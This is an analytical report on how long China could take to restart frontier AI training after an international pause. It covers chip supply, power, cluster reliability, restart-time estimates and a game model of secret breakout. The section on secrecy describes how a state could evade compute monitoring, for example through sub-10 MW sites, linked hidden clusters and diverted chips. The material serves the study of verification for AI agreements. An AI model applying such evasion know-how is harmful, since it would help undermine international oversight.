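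The evidence of idle capacity is mostly indirect. About a quarter of the racks in the Horinger district are empty, and an MIIT action plan aims to link public computing centres nationwide by 2028 so that they are better used. A private equity investor quoted by the South Korean site inews24 (2026) said many data centres are in the business of renting out racks and suffer without stable long-term customers. None of this shows how many working AI chips are idle, and good chips are probably scarce. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had to stop taking new subscribers in 2026 to save computing power for existing subscribers.

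Most of these centres could not host a large training run. Strider and SCSP identified over 750 EFLOPS of projected capacity, which divided among 250 centres gives about 3 EFLOPS each, or roughly 3,000 H100s in 16-bit terms. This average is rough, because the capacity figure and the number of centres may cover different sites. Centres in different cities can't normally be linked into one cluster, because chips in a training run exchange far more data than the links can carry. The centres also contain chips from different makers. Cunningham points out that these chips use different software, communication systems and number formats, and finds little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands.

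Small data centres could still help with work other than the final training run. Cunningham estimates that this run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model. Developers also have to test designs and data, train small trial versions and generate practice material, and they can divide much of this among separate sites. They could also install new chips in an under-used building with enough power and cooling, without waiting for construction.

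### Enough electricity for how many clusters?

Solar power alone gives a sense of scale. China installed 217 GW of panels in 2023 and 72.1 GW in the first half of 2026. Panels produce much less on average than these ratings, and the calculation below assumes 13% of their rated power over a year:

clusters supplied = new capacity × average output ÷ (1 GW × PUE)

With a PUE of 1.25, the panels from 2023 could supply about 22 clusters whose computers draw 1 GW each, and those from the first half of 2026 could supply about seven. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, 22 such clusters would hold about 12 million Ascend 950DTs, eight times Huawei's total chip output in 2026.

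Those panels also have to serve homes and factories, and they produce nothing at night, so a data centre also needs the grid or large batteries. But the calculation leaves out all new wind, coal and nuclear plants. National supply is therefore very unlikely to delay a restart, although a particular site might have to wait for a substation or power line. Plentiful electricity also lets China use less efficient chips.

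### Keeping thousands of chips running together

Because the chips in a training run depend on one another's results at every step, a single failed server can stop the whole job, as *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced chips, explains. Breakdowns become more frequent as the cluster grows:

average time to first failure ≈ average life of one part ÷ number of parts

If each network link lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have its first failure after about 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, cites the same estimate as less than half an hour. Some parts slow down instead of failing, and slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average.

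Engineers regularly save the state of the model, called a checkpoint, so that they can restart from the last one after a breakdown. *FFTrainer* (2025) calculates that a cluster with tens of thousands of chips is likely to break down about every three hours. With a checkpoint every half hour, the cluster would lose 19% of its useful computing, or about 34 minutes per breakdown. This time would go to repeating lost work, replacing the faulty machine, reloading the data and reconnecting the chips.

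New hardware fails more often, according to *SIGMA*. After a restart with freshly made Chinese chips, engineers would therefore need weeks to find and repair the weak parts, and extra construction workers can't shorten that time.

### Training on Ascend chips

Much of the evidence for Chinese chips concerns running finished models, which is easier than training them because separate groups of chips can serve different users. Even running a model can take a lot of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes getting two large models to run on 16 Ascend chips. Engineers had to make twelve changes to the source code, switch off several features that speed up processing and build extra software to handle recurring faults.

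The record for training is mixed:

| Model | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3, China Telecom | Up to 8,192 Ascend | Detailed report by the developers |
| LongCat-2.0, Meituan | Over 50,000 Chinese chips, probably Ascend 910B | Developer's statement and outside estimates |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Ascend, number undisclosed | Press reports of training entirely on Ascend |
| DeepSeek V4 | Ascend for some of the training | Use in the main training run not established |
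| DeepSeek R2 | Ascend | Failed, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips |

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what adapting the software involves. Just before a training run on thousands of chips, the same model gave different results on two kinds of hardware. The team gave both systems identical data, settings and starting weights. The first error score matched, so the forward calculation was correct, but the results of the next stage, which works out how to change the weights, did not match. By comparing intermediate values, the team traced the fault to weight decay, a routine that shrinks the weights slightly at each step and that one software package applied differently. Missing the fault could have wasted weeks of computing on a bad model. The team went on to train a model with over a trillion parameters.

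LongCat-2.0 is the strongest case for Chinese hardware. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that the food-delivery company trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens (pieces of text) without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. Meituan did not name the chip, but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which fits the Ascend 910B and rules out newer Ascend models. Cunningham estimates the computing with a standard formula:

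training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

Only 48 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token, which reduces the compute needed for training. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days, assuming the 30% utilisation that Huawei had reported for about 6,000 Ascend chips. Meituan has not published the actual duration or failure rate. LongCat-2.0 also performs below the leading models, so the run shows that a very large Chinese cluster can work, but not that it works efficiently.

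Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 can do as much training work as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs. A training run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, estimated at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs (range 33 to 146 days). The chips now at Horinger could complete the same run in two to four weeks, assuming 30% utilisation and productive training for 40 to 75% of the time. Huawei would have to run all three buildings as one cluster, which nobody has demonstrated with Ascend chips on that scale. Still, Horinger, with 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, could be large enough to train a very capable model.

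Chinese developers have continued to prefer Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unstable, poorly documented and buggy software for Chinese chips. That may be changing. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei could begin delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Bloomberg later reported that the chips for Ulanqab were not meant for training, which seems to conflict with Liang's account unless DeepSeek plans to train on other chips or has changed its plans.

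### The people who make it work

DeepSeek can recruit civil, electrical and cooling engineers from a large construction industry. It offered up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month for senior jobs in Ulanqab. Engineers who can find a fault like the one in weight decay are much rarer, and many of those who know Ascend chips best work for Huawei. The TeleChat3 report had 54 authors, 17 of whom were Huawei employees. If several companies restarted at once, they would compete for the same specialists, which is a reason for Beijing to concentrate on one or two projects.

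New teams can learn the work, though it takes time. Meituan's LongCat group has existed only since 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, and trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model about three years later. In the meantime it could practise on smaller models, which a strict halt would limit. An agreement that let companies keep running existing models would preserve some of the skill, since their engineers would still repair Ascend clusters every day, but they would get no practice in keeping a single training job running across 50,000 chips for a month.

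## Estimating how long a restart would take

Builders can put up a data centre while factories make the chips and a grid company lays the power line. Training can't begin until all three jobs are finished and engineers have tested the cluster. The time from the decision to restart until a new model exists is therefore:

restart time = longest of (chips, site, power) + commissioning + training

The estimates below are for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on about 100,000 chips. They are illustrative, because nobody has restarted frontier training after a halt and several of the inputs are assumptions.

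### Training time

Training is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40% utilisation:

training time = 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A run of this size is realistic for a frontier model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from Anthropic.

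The word "most" allows exceptions, and in a reply to that post, the forum user Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models used more. Nesov's example of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same cluster 87 days. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic was also using a stronger model internally by November, which the statement about released models doesn't cover.

Chinese chips would take longer. Cunningham estimates that a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 49 days. Scaling that up to 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 of them gives 102 days, with a range of 69 to 304 days. The older chips already at Horinger would take two to four months.

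These figures cover only the final run. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but would still need a lot of compute to run experiments and generate training data. If the final run is a fifth of the total, as Cunningham estimates, all the work on a new model would occupy 100,000 H100-class chips for about 145 days. A country that had kept its tested designs, data and training code could skip much of that work.

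### Estimates for the three starting points

Each total adds up assumptions that are all favourable, all moderate or all unfavourable, so the lowest and highest totals are unlikely. Figures are in months unless marked otherwise.

| Starting point | Chips, site or power | Commissioning | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chips intact: fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A: middle | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
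| A: slow | 6 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| B, factories intact: fast | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 | about 4 |
| B: middle | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | about 9 |
| B: slow | 20 | 3 | 10 | 33 |
| C, neither intact: foreign suppliers available | 46 | 1 | 3.4 | about 4 years |
| C: no foreign suppliers | – | – | – | perhaps 5 to 15 years |

The commissioning times are assumptions. New hardware takes weeks to debug, but no Chinese company has published how long it took to get 100,000 chips working together.

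In starting point A, China would have plenty of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI data that attribute 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China. Even if half had failed during a long halt, China would still have more than five times as many as the run needs. The fast case assumes that the chips are already in one suitable building and the network parts are in stock. In the slow case, workers have to collect the chips from many sites and wait for new switches and optical transceivers.

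The closest parallel is the reopening of idle mask lines in 2020, which suggests that two weeks would be very quick for a restart. Nine days after the State Council's notice, mask factories had recovered only 73% of their capacity, even though they didn't have to build anything. Each line could also make masks as soon as it reopened, whereas a training run can't start until the whole cluster works.

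In starting point B, the wait is the number of chips needed divided by the factories' yearly output:

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

The 240,000 figure is Epoch AI's estimate of how many Ascend 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026 with Chinese HBM. It excludes chips with slower or foreign memory. The fast case includes chips with foreign memory, which raises output to 750,000 a year. The slow case halves the middle figure, in case Chinese HBM production falls short. It also adds the five months an Ascend chip takes to complete, on the assumption that the factories had been making other products. The chips would then take 15 months.

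The fast and middle cases assume that the halt left suitable data centres empty. In the slow case, China needs a new site and takes 20 months to build it, as Huawei did at Horinger. That is longer than the wait for chips, so construction determines how long the restart takes. Electricity is not the slowest requirement in any of these cases, because 100,000 of these chips draw only about 180 MW.

In starting point C, the country has to rebuild its production lines first. Suppose foreign companies were free to sell machines and train engineers, as Kawasaki and Siemens were when China bought its high-speed trains. Building a chip factory takes about two years. Another year would allow two five-month rounds of yield improvements. The first production chips would arrive five months later, and accumulating 100,000 would take another five months. With commissioning and training, the total is just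 over four years, which is fairly close to the five years Chinese factories needed to produce high-speed trains in quantity. One year for raising yields is probably optimistic, since the memory maker CXMT was founded in 2016 and still had an HBM yield of only 20 to 30% in 2026.

If no foreign company would sell to China, the better parallel is the ventilator makers, which could have assembled more machines but lacked valves and sensors. The railway ministry's Zhang Shuguang thought that catching up without foreign technology might take more than ten years, and Scher and colleagues suggest that rebuilding a destroyed chip supply chain would take "a decade or more". China might be faster because its engineers would be rebuilding something they had built before, and its toolmakers have begun to deliver their own lithography machines. It might also be slower if the halt had closed those toolmakers.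 The range of 5 to 15 years is a judgement and was not calculated.

### Which input matters most

In starting point B, a government can choose how many chips to wait for. Waiting for more delays the start but shortens the run. If 20,000 chips arrive each month and train at the speed Cunningham estimates for the 950DT, the total in months for N chips is:

wait + training = N ÷ 20,000 + 336,000 ÷ N

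The total is 9.2 months with 50,000 chips, 8.4 with 100,000, 11.7 with 200,000 and almost 21 with 400,000. It is shortest with about 82,000 chips, when the wait and the run each take 4.1 months. The exact number matters little, though, because anything from 50,000 to 150,000 keeps the total below ten months.

At the best choice, the total follows a simple rule:

shortest total = 2 × √(chip-months needed ÷ chips arriving per month)

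Doubling chip output shortens the total time by 29%, as does halving the compute needed. The table applies the rule to several changes. It assumes that memory limits chip production, so that output rises in proportion to HBM yield, and it leaves out commissioning.

| Change | Best number of chips | Wait plus training |
|---|---|---|
| None (HBM yield about 25%, run of 10²⁶ FLOP) | 82,000 | 8.2 months |
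| HBM yield halves | 58,000 | 11.6 months |
| HBM yield doubles | 116,000 | 5.8 months |
| Run needs a third of the compute | 47,000 | 4.7 months |
| Run needs a sixth of the compute | 33,000 | 3.3 months |
| Experiments raise the compute fivefold | 183,000 | 18.3 months |

Algorithmic efficiency can matter most because it has no obvious ceiling. Yield can't exceed 100%, so raising it could at most quadruple output from today's level, which would halve the total time. The compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold. Two years of threefold gains would cut the compute to a ninth and the total time to a third. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms.

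A halt that froze chip production but let research continue would therefore leave a large gap. Research would also be harder to monitor than factories because it needs far less equipment. In starting point A, better algorithms shorten the training run but not the work of restoring the cluster, and yield doesn't matter because the chips already exist. In starting point C, rebuilding the factories takes so long that even shortening the training run to a week would hardly change the total time.

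### What secrecy costs

All these estimates are for an open restart, in which the government can use every tool that sped up the earlier build-outs. A secret project would have to give up several of those tools.

Public subsidies leave a record. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues identified China's solar subsidies by searching a legal database, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same for chip subsidies. Competition between cities involves many officials, banks and companies, any of whom might disclose what is happening by talking or advertising. DeepSeek's job adverts revealed its plans for a data centre in Ulanqab before the company had announced anything. Foreign purchases are even easier to detect. The railway ministry obtained its train designs through an open tender, and memory smugglers depend on dealers, some of whom have spoken to journalists.

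Orders to a few state-owned firms would still work in a secret restart, and China's more centralised policymaking would help keep those orders secret. But the firms would be limited to the chips, machines and specialists they already had. A factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to hide today, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A secret restart is therefore practical only from starting point A, or from B if somebody diverts chips from a declared factory.

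Secrecy also makes the run longer. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW site can power about 10,000 H100-class chips, which would take 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, compared with 29 days for 100,000 chips. The same run would take about 2.8 years on 10,000 Ascend 950DTs.

A government could try to combine several hidden sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, and distributed training could link them. Twenty such clusters would contain 100,000 chips. They would need a training method that exchanges far less data than usual, and each extra site would add staff and deliveries that inspectors could notice. New chips also perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt as those from a year earlier, so after three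 years a 10 MW site could hold about four times the computing power if the government could still get new chips.

How many chips inspectors would miss is extremely uncertain. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would leave about 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips untraced. *additional research for plan a*, a discussion on LessWrong, cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for detection. If that many chips could work as one cluster, they would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days. Estimates of secret breakout time therefore depend more on how well inspections work than on China's industrial record.

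Anthropic's disclosure has made some supporters of a pause more pessimistic. backslashN calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because small unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, would make all AI research public, and that would give a secret project the latest methods. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. In Nesov's example, a large model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still need 10²⁶ with methods three times as efficient. These are guesses by forum users, but the arithmetic behind the worry is sound. If a prohibited capability needed only a third of 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 hidden H100s could reach it in about three months.

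### How growing compute shortens the warning

The restart formula gives the time needed to repeat a training run of known size. It leaves out the research a country needs if it was behind its rival when the halt began. Gan's model from November 2026 covers this research for a case where a leader and a follower both pause, and the follower then secretly breaks the pause while the leader keeps to it.

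The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

Diffusion contributes less as the gap closes. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own, slower research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up.

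Compute in the model doubles every six months, but four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The later the cheating starts, the sooner the follower catches up:

| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Gan then combines these times with a simple game to find out how long both countries would prefer to keep the agreement. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 1.5 more than a race, and that difference limits what each country will pay for monitoring. At the assumed cost, it buys 0.0556 discoveries a month, or one every 18 months on average. From the same values, Gan calculates how tempting a breakout is, and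 so how long the follower's catch-up time must be:

shortest workable catch-up time = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

If catching up takes less than 6.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. The catch-up time falls below this threshold at month 18.9 of the pause, and until then both countries can rationally cooperate.

That date is very sensitive to the inputs:

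| Change in the model | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | month 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

The values and costs in the game are illustrative, and they set a low standard for success. At the cheapest level of monitoring that deters cheating, inspectors would discover a breakout in time in only 32% of cases. That risk is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes. Deterring a government that cared more about winning would require much closer monitoring.

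In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window is dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's computers.

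Some of the assumptions in Gan's model are too favourable to China, and others may be too unfavourable. The model's follower starts research at once with its chips already connected, which matches starting point A with no delay, so any time spent restoring clusters or making chips must be added to the estimate. Computing capacity at Horinger is also growing much more slowly than the model assumes. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity in the model raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. But a Chinese programme that relied less on ideas from abroad would catch up faster than the model's follower, because its own research would not slow as the gap closed.

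If both countries froze chip production, the catch-up time would not depend on how long the pause had lasted. Setting compute growth to zero in Gan's equation, with the other values unchanged, gives about 15 months. That is more than twice the minimum of 6.9 months, so cooperation could continue as long as the other conditions held. If the chips also wore out without being replaced, the catch-up time would be even longer.

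The freeze would have to come early, because it preserves whatever stock of chips exists when it begins. By the same calculation, a freeze starting in month 12 would hold the catch-up time at about 10.4 months, but one starting in month 24 would hold it at about 6.6, which is too short. These figures assume that the cheating country can't restart its chip factories during the breakout and that no better training methods appear in the meantime. But a country in starting point B could restart its factories within months.
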